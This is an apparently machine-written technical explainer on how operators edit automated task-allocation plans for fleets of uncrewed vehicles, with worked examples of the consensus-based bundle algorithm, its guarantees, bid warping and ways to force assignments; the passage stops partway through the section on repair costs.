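# Operator changes to automated task-allocation plans and the assumptions they break

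## How operators and planning algorithms share the work

An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, boat or ground robot with nobody aboard. When several of them work on one mission, *task allocation* is the decision about which vehicle does which tasks, and in what order. With more than a few vehicles, engineers usually leave this decision to an algorithm, the *planner*. A person, the *operator*, supervises the vehicles and may change the plan. A change is easy to make, often by dragging an icon across a screen, but its consequences are harder to foresee, because the planner has to fit every other task around it and because it can break assumptions that much of the planner's speed and reliability depends on.

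People are too slow to schedule a fleet of unmanned vehicles by hand for long. Ten tasks can be divided among four vehicles in just over a billion ways, counting the different orders in which each vehicle could do its tasks. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues describe OPS-USERS, a search-and-tracking system whose planner handled a problem of that size in less than a second. People need minutes or hours for such problems, while targets move and fuel runs down.

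### Supervising instead of piloting

The operator's role is called supervisory control. A person occasionally reads feedback from a computer and sends it commands, and the computer runs the process in between. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes the control of an uncrewed aircraft as three nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The middle loop handles navigation, including waypoints, arrival times and no-fly zones. The outermost loop is the mission, where someone judges what the sensors show and decides what to do about it. If an inner loop fails, the loops around it fail too, so a person who has to fly by hand has little attention left for the mission. The Predator and Shadow drones of the time each needed a crew of two.

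To put one person in charge of many vehicles, designers automate the inner control loops and leave the outermost one to the person. The number of vehicles one person can manage depends on how much is automated and on the pace of the mission. In the studies that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed, that number was two for small aircraft if the automation was reliable, five for combat aircraft on a mission against air defenses, and up to twelve for Tomahawk missiles that flew and navigated by themselves.

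Governments now announce much larger numbers of drones per operator. In January 2025 Sweden's defence minister, Pål Jonson, said Saab had spent a year developing a system that lets one soldier control up to 100 small drones (Jennings, *Sweden to field fast-tracked 'swarming drone' capability, says defence minister*). A year later Chinese state television put the figure at more than 200 for a test by a military university (Rediff, *One operator, 200 drones*, 2026). These are official claims, and such figures are little evidence of how much of the plan a soldier can change once the drones are in the air. Engineers at another Chinese developer claim that their drones finish the mission together even with no signal (Foreign Policy Research Institute, *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, 2026), but the operator could not then send them changes to the plan.

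An American program deals more directly with the operator's role. On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and its partners opened a $100 million prize challenge for software that turns a commander's voice, text or touch into instructions for a whole fleet. In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan asks for plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". On 19 November the Department of War announced that it had advanced the program, which lets a single operator direct a mixed fleet. It will publish the results when the challenge ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). There is not yet public evidence of how well such software handles a change of plan.

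### What goes into a plan

A planner needs some way to tell a good plan from a bad one. The *score function* is the formula that does this, and it contains only what its designers put in. Guillet, Grand and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Consensus-based Task Allocation Algorithms with Bid Intercession to Foster Mixed-Initiative*, use a standard version. Let $x_{ij}$ equal 1 if vehicle $i$ does task $j$ and 0 if it does not, and let $p_i$ be the order in which vehicle $i$ does its tasks. The planner looks for the assignment and the orderings that maximize

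$$\sum_i \sum_j c_{ij}(x_i, p_i)\, x_{ij}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the value of having vehicle $i$ do task $j$. That value may depend on the vehicle's other tasks ($x_i$ is its full list) and on their order, since a detour is cheap for a drone that is passing anyway.

In practice $c_{ij}$ can be very simple. In their search-and-rescue simulations, Guillet and colleagues based it only on distance and skill. It was zero if the robot lacked the necessary skill, and otherwise one divided by the length of the shortest path to the task, so a task four steps away was worth 1/4 and a task eight steps away 1/8.

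A *hard constraint* rules a plan out, whatever its score. In the formulation above, no task may go to two vehicles and no vehicle may hold more than a fixed number of tasks. OPS-USERS also required each vehicle to return to base before its fuel ran out. A *soft constraint* only lowers the score of a plan that violates it. If a delivery is due at noon, a hard deadline rules out a plan that arrives at 12:01, but with a soft deadline the planner will choose that plan if the delay allows a gain elsewhere that outweighs the penalty. An operator who uses a soft constraint to forbid something may therefore still get a plan that does it.

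Planners also differ in where the computing happens. In *centralized* planning, one computer collects information from the vehicles, works out the whole plan and sends each vehicle its part. In *decentralized* planning, each vehicle works out its own part on an onboard computer and settles conflicts with the others by radio. OPS-USERS used both. Its vehicles ran the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), in which they bid for tasks and exchange bids until they agree, so they could swap tasks among themselves and carry on if the link to the ground failed. On the ground, a centralized version of the planner let the operator try out a change before sending it. A change to a centralized plan is made in one place, but a change to a decentralized plan has to spread from vehicle to vehicle, and until it does, two vehicles may be following different plans.

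### The edits an operator can make

Guillet and colleagues set their motivating example after an earthquake. A ground robot, A, and two drones, B and C, have to bring medical supplies to survivors in a damaged building. With a few invented tasks added, the same team can illustrate the main kinds of edit:

- Force an assignment: drone B takes the supplies, whatever the scores favor.
- Forbid an assignment: ground robot A does not take the supplies, and B and C may settle it between them.
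- Add or remove a task: someone also searches the car park behind the school, or nobody inspects the bridge any more.
- Reorder tasks: drone C visits the clinic before the bridge instead of after it.
- Add a constraint: no ground robot enters the street in front of the building.
- Change the weights in the score function: a minute of delay now counts twice as much against a plan as it did.

Each of these changes affects a different part of the formula. Forcing an assignment fixes a single $x_{ij}$ at 1, and forbidding one fixes it at 0. Reordering fixes part of one vehicle's $p_i$. A new task adds terms to the sum, and a new constraint removes every plan that breaks it. New weights change $c_{ij}$, possibly for every vehicle and every task, including tasks the operator was not thinking about. A forced assignment, by contrast, leaves the score function unchanged, so the next delivery to the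 same building will go to the ground robot again.

Few systems let the operator make every kind of change. In OPS-USERS, the operator decided which tasks belonged in the plan, and the planner decided which vehicle did them. Cummings and colleagues chose this division to limit the operator's workload, since directing vehicles one by one soon takes up all of a person's attention. The operator could right-click on the map to create a search task with a priority and a time window, or drag an unassigned task into a triangle labelled "assign" to see whether it would fit. If time or fuel was short, or higher-priority tasks filled the schedule, the planner rejected the task and it came back out of the triangle. Guillet and colleagues wanted the operator to be able to dictate assignments, so their method lets a person direct a task to a particular robot, or to the drones as a class, and gives that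 choice priority over the robots' own bids.

A plan can either wait until the operator approves it (*management by consent*) or go ahead unless the operator vetoes it in time (*management by exception*). OPS-USERS used management by consent, which requires the operator's attention at every replan. Management by exception requires less attention, but it encourages automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's recommendation without checking it. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite the US Army's Patriot missile system in the Iraq war, which gave its crews about 15 seconds to veto. It shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The displays were confusing and often wrong and the crews lacked training, so automation bias is at most part of the explanation, but the power to veto gave little protection under those conditions.

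### Why planners need correcting

The weakness behind most edits is usually called *brittleness*. A brittle planner does well in the situations its designers foresaw and badly in others, and its output can look equally certain in both. Cummings and colleagues say planners are brittle because they can account only for the quantifiable variables that were identified as critical during design. The planner may solve the problem it was designed for perfectly well after the problem on the ground has changed.

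In the earthquake example, the planner assigns the delivery to the ground robot because it is closest. The operator knows two things that are missing from the calculation. Aftershocks have left the building unstable, so a heavy robot could bring more of it down, and the sensors missed a power line across the robot's route. Engineers would call both unmodeled factors, but they need different fixes. The planner already works with routes, so the power line is an error in its map. Once someone marks the street as closed, the path gets longer and the robot's score falls. Correcting the map can't account for the strength of the building, because the score includes only distance and skill, so the operator has to overrule the assignment or add a constraint.

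The planner's task list may be incomplete. For example, an operator who sees smoke in the distance can infer a fire and send a firefighting robot before any robot has detected the fire. The planner may also lack information about the vehicles. OPS-USERS tracked uncertainty about where targets might be, but it could not represent doubt about a vehicle's health or about whether a task would go as planned. It therefore had no way to use an operator's observation that one drone kept drifting off course.

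Priorities also change. In the OPS-USERS experiments, a simulated command center sent the operator new target priorities by chat message, and the planner could not use them until the operator entered them.

Other edits make up for a lack of computing time. The OPS-USERS vehicles planned their search paths only four waypoints ahead, because the computation needed to plan a path grows exponentially with its length. Without intervention, they could neglect promising areas far away. The operator only had to look farther ahead than the vehicles did, and corrected this by placing search tasks in remote areas.

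A score function that modelled more factors would surely remove some operator edits, but operators would still need to make others, since nobody can list in advance everything that might matter in a collapsed town. Guillet and colleagues also argue that each extra factor needs a model, data and computing time, and that the delays get worse as robots and tasks multiply.

Cummings and colleagues point out that a planner with a fixed score function treats a plan that scores 1 percent higher as better, even though the people who depend on the plan may find the two equally good. OPS-USERS partly allowed for this by alerting the operator only when a new plan offered a 10 percent improvement.

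### Three disagreements that look the same

Suppose the operator drags the medical delivery from ground robot A to drone B, and the predicted score drops. Any of three different things may have happened, and the screen looks the same in each case.

The operator may know a fact that is missing from the planner's data, such as the power line. The drop in score is then misleading, because the planner is comparing B's trip with a trip that A cannot make. Forcing the assignment fixes this delivery, but it is better to add the fact to the map or the constraints, which also keeps the planner from sending other ground robots down the same street.

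The operator may instead want something the score function doesn't measure, such as keeping a robot in reserve. Perhaps robot A could make the trip safely and arrive first, but it is the only one that can clear rubble, and the operator would rather hold it back in case someone is found under a wall. This lowers the plan's score, but the operator accepts that. If the preference is going to last, changing the weights or adding a term to the score will work better than forcing the assignment, which the operator might have to repeat at every replan.

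The operator may also be mistaken. They may have misread B's battery level or overlooked that A passes the building on its way to another task. In either case, the planner's score is right and the edit makes the mission worse. A display that shows which tasks will now run late gives the operator a chance to undo the change.

The size of the drop does not show which of these it is, because the drop is calculated with the formula in dispute. A blunder can produce a large drop, and so can a change made because a road has become impassable. The categories also overlap. When headquarters raises the priority of a target, the operator has learned what headquarters wants, and the planner needs new weights. An operator who is right about the power line may still be wrong to pick B over C.

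A system that assumes the operator always knows better will carry out the operator's mistakes, but one that resists every edit it scores as worse will block the operator when its own information is most out of date. Asking for a reason would help distinguish mistakes from better information, though the operator may not have time to give one. Dragging an icon from A to B records only the choice, whereas "Keep the ground robots off that street, there's a line down" also gives the reason. This is a good argument for the plain-language tasking that the Pentagon is trying to buy, provided the software can turn the sentence into the right constraint.

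## How the consensus-based bundle algorithm works and what it assumes

The effect of an operator's edit on the rest of the plan depends on how the planner divided the tasks. In CBBA, which the OPS-USERS vehicles ran, the vehicles auction tasks among themselves without a central auctioneer. In each round, they first choose tasks to bid for, then compare bids and settle conflicts. Choi, Brunet and How published the algorithm in 2009, and *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) still describes it as a cornerstone of decentralized task allocation.

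### Building a bundle

In the first phase, each vehicle chooses tasks for itself without consulting the others. Its *bundle* lists these tasks in the order it added them, and its *path* lists the same tasks in the order it will do them. A drone might add the clinic first because it is worth the most, and then add the bridge because it lies on the way there. Its bundle is then clinic, bridge, but its path is bridge, clinic.

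The vehicle's bid for a task is the *marginal gain*, the score it adds to its own plan by taking that one task more. Buckman, How and Choi (2018), in *Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation*, write vehicle $i$'s bid for task $j$ as

$$c_{ij} = \max_n S_i(p_i \oplus_n j) - S_i(p_i)$$

where $S_i(p_i)$ is the score of the vehicle's present path and $p_i \oplus_n j$ is the same path with task $j$ inserted at position $n$. The vehicle tries the task in every position, keeps the best one, and subtracts the score it already had.

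Each agent calculates the gain from adding each task outside its bundle and sets aside those for which it has already received a higher bid. It adds the remaining task with the largest gain, then recalculates, since the new task may have changed what the others are worth. It stops when the bundle is full or no remaining task is worth bidding for.

This procedure is *greedy*, meaning that it always takes the best next step and never compares whole combinations. This saves much computing. A vehicle with room for five tasks out of 30 has 142,506 possible bundles, but it can build one greedily by calculating marginal gain at most 140 times.

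### Settling conflicts

Several vehicles will usually have put the same task in their bundles. To resolve these conflicts, each vehicle records the highest bid it has received for every task, the vehicle that made the bid, and timestamps showing how recent its information about each other vehicle is. It sends this record to its neighbors, the vehicles in direct radio contact, and merges their records with its own. In general, higher bids replace lower ones and newer information replaces older. Vehicles also withdraw bids, and without the timestamps a high bid could keep circulating after the vehicle that made it had given up the task.

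When a vehicle finds that another has outbid it for a task, it gives up that task and every task it added afterwards, because it calculated the later bids on the assumption that it would hold the earlier task. If a drone bid for the bridge because it would pass it on the way to the clinic, and then loses the clinic, its bid for the bridge is out of date. The vehicle keeps the tasks it added before the lost one, because those bids did not depend on it. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) gives the same reason for dropping the later tasks in an asynchronous version of CBBA, in which the vehicles do not have to bid in step.

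The number of tasks a vehicle gives up therefore depends on where the lost task was in its bundle. A vehicle gives up only one task if it loses the one it added last, but gives up the whole bundle if it loses the one it added first. The path does not affect this, so an operator cannot tell from routes on a map which tasks a vehicle would release.

In the original version, vehicles keep the rest of their bundles from one round to the next. In a later version, they empty their bundles at the start of every round and rebuild them. Buckman and colleagues show that both versions lead to the same plan if the vehicles have all the tasks at the start. The versions differ when a task arrives late, so they developed partial resets as a compromise.

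### A case with four tasks

Suppose vehicles A and B can take at most two tasks each, and a task's score does not depend on what else the vehicle is doing. The scores are:

| Vehicle | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

A first bids 10 on task 1 and 9 on task 2, which fills its bundle. B's best task is also task 1, so it bids 8 on that first and then 6 on task 3. When they exchange bids, B finds that A has bid more for task 1, so B gives up task 1. It also gives up task 3, because it added task 3 after task 1.

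B now rebuilds its bundle with A's bids on record. It cannot beat A's bids of 10 on task 1 and 9 on task 2, so it takes task 3 with a bid of 6 and task 4 with a bid of 5. The next exchange produces no conflict.

| Step | A's bundle | B's bundle |
|---|---|---|
| First bids | 1 (10), 2 (9) | 1 (8), 3 (6) |
| After the first exchange | 1 (10), 2 (9) | empty |
| Second bids | 1 (10), 2 (9) | 3 (6), 4 (5) |
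| After the second exchange | 1 (10), 2 (9) | 3 (6), 4 (5) |

The total is 30. No plan can do better, since each task has gone to the vehicle with the higher score for it.

B released task 3, which A had never bid for, and then took it back at the same score. The release achieved nothing because B's score for task 3 did not depend on task 1. CBBA applies the release rule in every case, so a change to one task can reopen bidding on others, even when they end up with the same vehicle as before.

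### When the bidding ends

Choi, Brunet and How proved that the process reaches *convergence*, the point at which all vehicles agree on one plan without conflicts and stop changing bids. *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025) gives an upper limit of $N_{\min} D$ rounds. $N_{\min}$ is the number of tasks or the total number the bundles can hold, whichever is smaller. $D$ is the *network diameter*, the number of radio hops between the two vehicles farthest apart in the network. A and B are in direct contact and have four tasks, so their limit is four rounds, of which they needed two.

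The limit holds only if the network stays connected and its links do not change, the vehicles resolve conflicts synchronously, and a vehicle's bids do not rise as it adds tasks to its bundle. The proof relies mainly on the last condition. No vehicle can ever beat the highest bid in the fleet, which in the small case is A's 10 on task 1, because adding tasks never raises a bid. A will not have to release task 1 either, because it is the first task in A's bundle. The bid reaches every vehicle within $D$ rounds, which makes the assignment of task 1 final. The same argument then applies to the highest bid on the remaining tasks, and so on.

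CBBA produces the same plan as a centralized greedy procedure, in which a single computer with every vehicle's scores repeatedly makes the most valuable assignment still available. That computer would assign the tasks in the same order: task 1 to A for 10, task 2 to A for 9, task 3 to B for 6 and task 4 to B for 5. A ground station with the same scores as the vehicles can therefore preview an edit, as the one in OPS-USERS did, without waiting for the vehicles to bid.

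Fleets usually agree well before the limit. Johnson, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *Decentralized Task Allocation Using Local Information Consistency Assumptions*, simulated 20 vehicles with 200 tasks and an average network diameter of 10. An auction that settled one task at a time across the whole fleet took nearly 2,000 rounds. CBBA needed less than a tenth as many, because vehicles mostly compete with others close by and can settle those conflicts locally. No vehicle can directly observe that the others have finished, so in this version they stop only once no bid has changed for twice as many rounds as the network diameter.

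### What the 50 percent guarantee requires

A greedy plan can score well below the best plan available. Suppose two other vehicles, P and Q, can take one task each. P scores 10 on task 1 and 9 on task 2, while Q scores 9 on task 1 and 0 on task 2. The greedy plan gives task 1 to P, which leaves Q with no task that would add to the score, so the total is 10. If P took task 2 and Q took task 1, the total would be 18. An operator who made that change would raise the plan's score using only information the planner already had.

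CBBA's best-known guarantee limits such losses by ensuring that its plan scores at least half as much as the best possible plan. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) cites this figure for problems that maximize a total score. It also cites work showing that CBBA's usual scores are poorly suited to minimizing a total, such as the combined distance the vehicles travel.

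The figure of one half is older than CBBA. According to *Deterministic (1/2 + ε)-Approximation for Submodular Maximization over a Matroid* (2018), Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey showed in 1978 that a greedy procedure reaches at least half the optimum under three conditions. Adding a task must never lower the total score, a task must never gain value from the presence of others, and the constraints must form a single *matroid*. In a matroid, every part of a permitted combination is also permitted, and a smaller permitted combination can always take on some item from a larger one and still be permitted.

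The rule that a task goes to at most one vehicle is a matroid constraint. *An Auction-based Coordination Strategy for Task-Constrained Multi-Agent Stochastic Planning with Submodular Rewards* (2022) derives CBBA's 50 percent guarantee from that rule alone. *Threshold Greedy Based Task Allocation for Multiple Robot Operations* (2019) also uses a single matroid, but it places no limit on how many tasks a robot can take. CBBA normally has such a limit, which is a second matroid constraint.

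With more matroids, the guarantee gets weaker. For $k$ of them it is $1/(k+1)$, a result that *A Framework for the Secretary Problem on the Intersection of Matroids* (2017) dates to the late 1970s. *The Maximum Traveling Salesman Problem with Submodular Rewards* (2012) gives a finer version,

$$\frac{1}{p + \kappa}$$

where $p$ is the number of matroids and $\kappa$, the *curvature*, measures how much value a task can lose because of other tasks. It is 0 if tasks do not affect one another's value and 1 if other tasks can make a task worthless. Applied to CBBA, the formula gives these minimum shares of the optimum:

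| | Scores independent of other tasks | Scores that can diminish to nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on tasks per vehicle | the full optimum | one half |
| Limit on tasks per vehicle | one half | one third |

The case of A and B belongs in the lower left cell, so the 50 percent guarantee covers it, although their plan happens to be optimal.

A plan in the lower right cell really can fall below one half. Let P and Q now take up to two tasks each, with these scores for a vehicle that holds nothing yet:

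| Vehicle | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 21 | 11 | 20 | 20 |
| Q | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The tasks might be photographs of an area. For P, task 1 shows some of the same ground as tasks 3 and 4, so if P does task 1, tasks 3 and 4 are worth 10 each. P takes task 1 for 21 and then its next best, task 2, for 11, which fills its bundle. Q cannot outbid P on either task and scores nothing on the other two, so the total is 32. If P took tasks 3 and 4 and Q took tasks 1 and 2, the total would be 70. CBBA reaches 46 percent of the optimum here, even though no bids rise and no communication fails.

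Task limits also create a problem in the proof of the 50 percent figure. Johnson and colleagues gave a new proof in 2017, modelled on one by Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002), in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*, for auctions in which each further item is worth less to a buyer. The proof starts with the best possible plan and moves one task at a time to the vehicle that won it in the auction, tracking how much value each move can lose. Johnson and colleagues treat limits as restricting the plans to which the score function applies. In the photography example, the best plan assigns tasks 3 and 4 to P. Moving task 1 to P would give it three tasks, and the score function does not apply to such a plan. The proof works when vehicles have room for these moves, but it does not establish 50 percent for every fleet with full bundles.

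This is a worst case, and ordinary missions usually go better. Qu, Brown and Li (2018), in *Distributed Greedy Algorithm for Multi-Agent Task Assignment Problem with Submodular Utility Functions*, studied a related problem in which each agent selects one task and several agents may share it. They proved a bound of $1/(1+\kappa)$ and showed that some cases come arbitrarily close to it, but the average result in their simulations was much better. The guarantee protects against a disastrous plan, but it gives little indication of how good a particular plan is or whether an operator could improve it.

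### Why rising bids cause trouble

The condition that bids must not rise has a name, *diminishing marginal gains* (DMG). It means that a task never becomes more valuable to a vehicle because the vehicle already holds others. If $F_{ij}(b_i)$ is the marginal gain of task $j$ for vehicle $i$ with bundle $b_i$, the condition is

$$F_{ij}(b_i) \ge F_{ij}(b_i \oplus k) \quad \text{for every other task } k,$$

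where $b_i \oplus k$ is the same bundle with task $k$ added at the end. It is a form of *submodularity*, the general mathematical property behind the result of 1978.

Johnson, Choi and colleagues (2012) show in *Allowing Non-Submodular Score Functions in Distributed Task Allocation* that without diminishing marginal gain (DMG), an auction with only two vehicles and two tasks can go on forever. In a version of their example with numbers added, task 1 is worth 10 to vehicle P, and task 2 is worth nothing by itself but 12 once P has task 1. For vehicle Q, task 2 is worth 10, and task 1 is worth nothing by itself but 12 once Q has task 2.

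In the first round, P bids 10 on task 1 and then 12 on task 2. Q bids 10 on task 2 and then 12 on task 1. When they exchange bids, each vehicle finds that it has been outbid on its first task. It gives up that task and, under the release rule, its second task too.

In the second round, neither vehicle can beat the other's bid of 12 on its preferred task, and the remaining task is worth nothing to it without the preferred one. Both vehicles therefore send empty bundles. This clears the old bids from their records, so in the third round they repeat their first-round bids. The cycle never ends, although either vehicle could do both tasks for a total of 22.

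A planner cannot rely on detecting and breaking such cycles because, according to Johnson and colleagues, a cycle can involve any number of vehicles and tasks, and a fleet that gets out of one can fall into another.

Even an ordinary mission can violate DMG if the score accounts for travel distance. Suppose a task earns 100 points and each unit of distance subtracts 10 points for fuel. A drone is 4 units from task 1 and 5 units from task 2, and the tasks are 1 unit apart. At the start, task 1 is worth 60 points and task 2 is worth 50. Once the drone has added task 1 to its plan, task 2 is only 1 unit farther on, so it is worth 90. Any planner that gives credit for visiting places close together will produce such increases. Whether they cause a cycle depends on the other vehicles' bids, but they remove the guarantee that there won't be one.

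Some realistic scores satisfy DMG. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a reward that falls steadily until a vehicle reaches the task, which satisfies DMG if going to a place directly never takes longer than going by way of somewhere else. Even then, uncertain travel times can break DMG. A planner that estimates them from random samples may draw a slow direct trip to a task and a fast trip by way of another task. In that sample, doing the other task first appears to make the later one more valuable.

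### Bid warping

The simplest repair is to replace the score with one that satisfies DMG. The planner could deduct travel from each task's score as if the drone flew there from its starting position, so task 2 would always be worth 50. The vehicles would then agree, but they would ignore the savings from visiting neighboring tasks together. In simulations by Johnson and colleagues in 2012, vehicles using this score picked tasks near their starting points rather than tasks that fitted their routes. The predicted scores were also usually wrong, which is a problem for an operator who has to judge an edit by its predicted score.

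Choi, Brunet and How had suggested another repair in 2009, which was to stop a vehicle from bidding more for a task than it had in the previous round. In the example of P and Q, neither vehicle bids in the second round. Their later bids can then never rise above zero, so no vehicle does either task.

Johnson and colleagues' own solution is *bid warping*. A vehicle uses the true marginal gain $c_{ij}$ to rank the tasks it might add, but announces a possibly lower bid to the others:

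$$\bar{c}_{ij} = \min(c_{ij},\ \bar{c}_{\text{last}})$$

where $\bar{c}_{\text{last}}$ is the bid it announced for the task it added just before. The first bid in a bundle has nothing before it and stays as it is. The drone with the fuel costs still ranks task 2 at 90 after taking task 1, but announces a bid of 60. Its announced bids therefore never rise from one task in the bundle to the next, and to the other vehicles they look like bids from a score function with diminishing gains.

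With bid warping, P and Q no longer cycle. P announces 10 for task 1 and lowers its bid for task 2 from 12 to 10 to match. Q also announces 10 for each task. The algorithm settles ties by a fixed rule, for instance in favor of the vehicle with the lower number. If that is P, it wins both tasks and the plan earns the full 22 points, because warping changes the bids but not the value of doing the tasks.

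Bid warping slows convergence only slightly. Johnson and colleagues proved in 2017 that bid-warped CBBA converges in at most $2N_tD$ rounds, where $N_t$ is the number of tasks. The score function need not have diminishing gains, but it must always give a vehicle the same score for the same bundle and information. In their simulations, which had 200 tasks and a fuel penalty and were averaged over 500 missions for each fleet size, bid-warped CBBA scored as well as planners that required the whole fleet to share information before each step. CBBA with the simplified score converged slightly faster but scored considerably lower, and some of that gap remained even with 20 vehicles.

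The plan's quality depends on how badly the true score violates DMG. For scores that never fall when a vehicle takes another task, Johnson and colleagues proved that the best possible plan is worth at most $2+\epsilon$ times the plan from bid-warped CBBA. The term $\epsilon$ measures the violation and is 0 if gains diminish, which gives the familiar guarantee of at least half the best plan's value, with the same difficulty about task limits. No useful value of $\epsilon$ exists for their own fuel-penalty missions. Bid-warped CBBA did well on those missions in simulation because the tasks were scattered at random, so a greedy choice rarely cut a vehicle off from many other tasks.

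Bid warping can also leave every task unassigned. Suppose five tasks are close together, 12 units from every vehicle, each with a reward of 100, and fuel costs 10 per unit of distance. The first task takes 120 in fuel to reach and earns only 100, so no vehicle bids for it. A single vehicle that did all five would earn 500 for little more than 120 in fuel, and an operator could see at once that the trip was worthwhile. The algorithm leaves the tasks unassigned because it chooses one task at a time, and a centralized greedy planner would do the same.

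Engineers still use the method for scores that do not fully meet CBBA's assumptions. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) applies it to satellites that divide Earth observations among themselves. Each satellite values an observation by solving a scheduling problem with and without it and taking the difference, which does not always shrink as the satellite takes on more observations.

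### Assumptions that an edit can break

CBBA relies on four assumptions that matter when an operator changes the plan:

- The score function is complete. CBBA's guarantees compare plans only by their scores, so they do not cover unmodeled factors such as the unstable building. *An Auction-based Coordination Strategy for Task-Constrained Multi-Agent Stochastic Planning with Submodular Rewards* adds that, when tasks may fail, the guarantee concerns expected reward and not what the vehicles actually collect.

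- Bids do not rise as a vehicle takes on more tasks. An operator who adds a bonus for having the same drone photograph both ends of a bridge makes the second photograph worth more once the drone has the first. Without bid warping, that edit can start a cycle. Rules that link the tasks of different vehicles raise further problems, for which Whitten, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, extended the algorithm.

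- The vehicles work from the same information. Each vehicle calculates its own bids, so if a new priority reaches A but not B, they may still agree on a plan, but their bids no longer measure the same thing. The edit also has to stay fixed while they bid. If the operator raises a task's value halfway through, a vehicle can suddenly beat a bid that the others had treated as settled. After any change, outdated bids can take up to $D$ rounds to disappear, or longer if the network loses messages or breaks apart.

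- Every task is open to every vehicle that could do it. CBBA finds a good vehicle for a task by letting the others try to outbid it, and a forced assignment removes that competition. Vehicles can still agree when some of them may not bid for certain tasks, as Qu and colleagues show for their related algorithm, in which each agent has its own list of permitted tasks. The performance guarantee then compares the result only with the best plan that obeys those restrictions, and that plan may be much worse than the best plan without them.

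## Forcing an assignment and what it costs

In the four-task case above, A does tasks 1 and 2, B does tasks 3 and 4, and the plan scores 30. Suppose the operator orders A to do task 3, perhaps because B's camera is blurry. If the software just has A bid its usual score of 4 for task 3, A loses to B's standing bid of 6 and the order has no effect. To enforce the order, the software has to change either which tasks the vehicles may choose or what they bid.

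### Ways to enter the order

One way is to take away the vehicle's other options. Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues, in *A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, did this with max-sum, a decentralized algorithm that works without an auction. Max-sum treats vehicles and tasks as points in a network and links each vehicle to the tasks it could do. Messages travel along the links until each vehicle $i$ has a figure $z_i(x_i)$ for every option $x_i$, which estimates the highest total the whole fleet could reach if $i$ took that option. The vehicle then picks

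$$x_i^* = \arg\max_{x_i \in D_i} z_i(x_i)$$

where $D_i$ is the set of tasks open to it. When the operator sends vehicle $i$ to task $j$, the software sets $D_i = \{j\}$. This deletes the links from $i$ to all other tasks, so the vehicle has only one option left, and the others rearrange themselves around it. If three drones are going to points X, Y and Z and the operator sends the first one to Y, the other two divide X and Z between them.

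In a network without loops, the values max-sum computes are exact. They stay exact after an operator forces an assignment, because this deletes links and deleting links never creates a loop. The operator may still dislike the new plan, and participants in the study by Ramchurn and colleagues sometimes changed it again by hand.

The same method works badly in CBBA, where a vehicle holds a list of tasks. If A may do only task 3, B takes tasks 1 and 4, nobody does task 2, and the plan scores 17. Letting only A bid for task 3 instead doesn't help either. A still fills its list with tasks 1 and 2, B takes task 4, and nobody does task 3.

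Guillet and colleagues let the operator bid on a vehicle's behalf. They call this *intercession* and name their version of the algorithm I-CBBA. Every bid carries a priority level, 0 for the robots and 1 for the operator. When a vehicle has two bids for the same task, the higher-priority bid replaces the other. The auction then compares vehicles as usual, and the highest bid wins. In their earthquake example, ground robot A bids 10 for the delivery, drone C bids 8 and drone B bids 6. To send B, the operator enters a bid of 11 for it, which replaces B's 6 and beats A's 10. If either drone will do, the operator can multiply both drones' bids by ten, and C wins with 80 against B's 60.

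The priority level only determines which number is used as B's bid, so a bid of 11 wins B the delivery only as long as A bids less. In the simulations by Guillet and colleagues, a robot's bid rises as it gets closer to a task, so A could win the delivery back if it drove past the building while doing another task.

A forced bid must also be high enough relative to the vehicle's bids on other tasks. In the four-task case, a forced bid of 7 for A on task 3 beats B's 6, but A adds the tasks with its highest bids first, so tasks 1 and 2 fill its list before it reaches task 3. The forced bid has to be higher than A's bid of 9 on task 2.

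Even a bid of 100 can fail if it arrives after A has filled its bundle. Under the published rules, a vehicle with a full bundle does not look for more tasks, and an override makes it release only the task that the override concerns. A holds tasks 1 and 2, so an override on task 3 releases neither. To make room, the operator would also have to lower A's bid on task 2, or the software would have to empty A's bundle and let it start again. Guillet and colleagues describe bundles that can grow until no tasks are left, which avoids the problem.

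The rules also ignore an override of zero, so an operator who wants to forbid an assignment has to enter a tiny positive bid for the vehicle instead. The vehicle will still win the task if no other vehicle bids for it.

The remaining option is to take the forced assignment out of the auction. The software writes task 3 into A's plan, removes it from the tasks on offer and cuts A's remaining capacity from two tasks to one. A then calculates its other bids with task 3 already on its route. Nobody has to choose a bid value for task 3, and no later bid can undo the order. The drawback is that B must be told that task 3 is no longer available. When the operator bids for A instead, only A needs to receive the order, because B receives A's bid as part of the normal auction. The software could also remove A from the auction along with the task, which is simpler still, but this wastes A's second place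 and brings the score back down to 17.

### Where the lost points go

The cost of the order depends on what the software does after moving task 3:

| Plan | A's tasks | B's tasks | Nobody's | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | none | 30 |
| Task 3 moved, no repair | 1, 3 | 4 | 2 | 19 |
| Greedy repair | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | none | 22 |
| Best plan that honors the order | 2, 3 | 1, 4 | none | 26 |

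A has no room for a third task, so if the software simply moves task 3 to A, A drops task 2, the one it added last. B now has a free place, but without a repair step it doesn't bid for task 2, and the plan scores 19. Greedy repair gives task 2 to B, which adds 3 points. A full new auction with task 3 reserved for A produces the same plan, with a score of 22.

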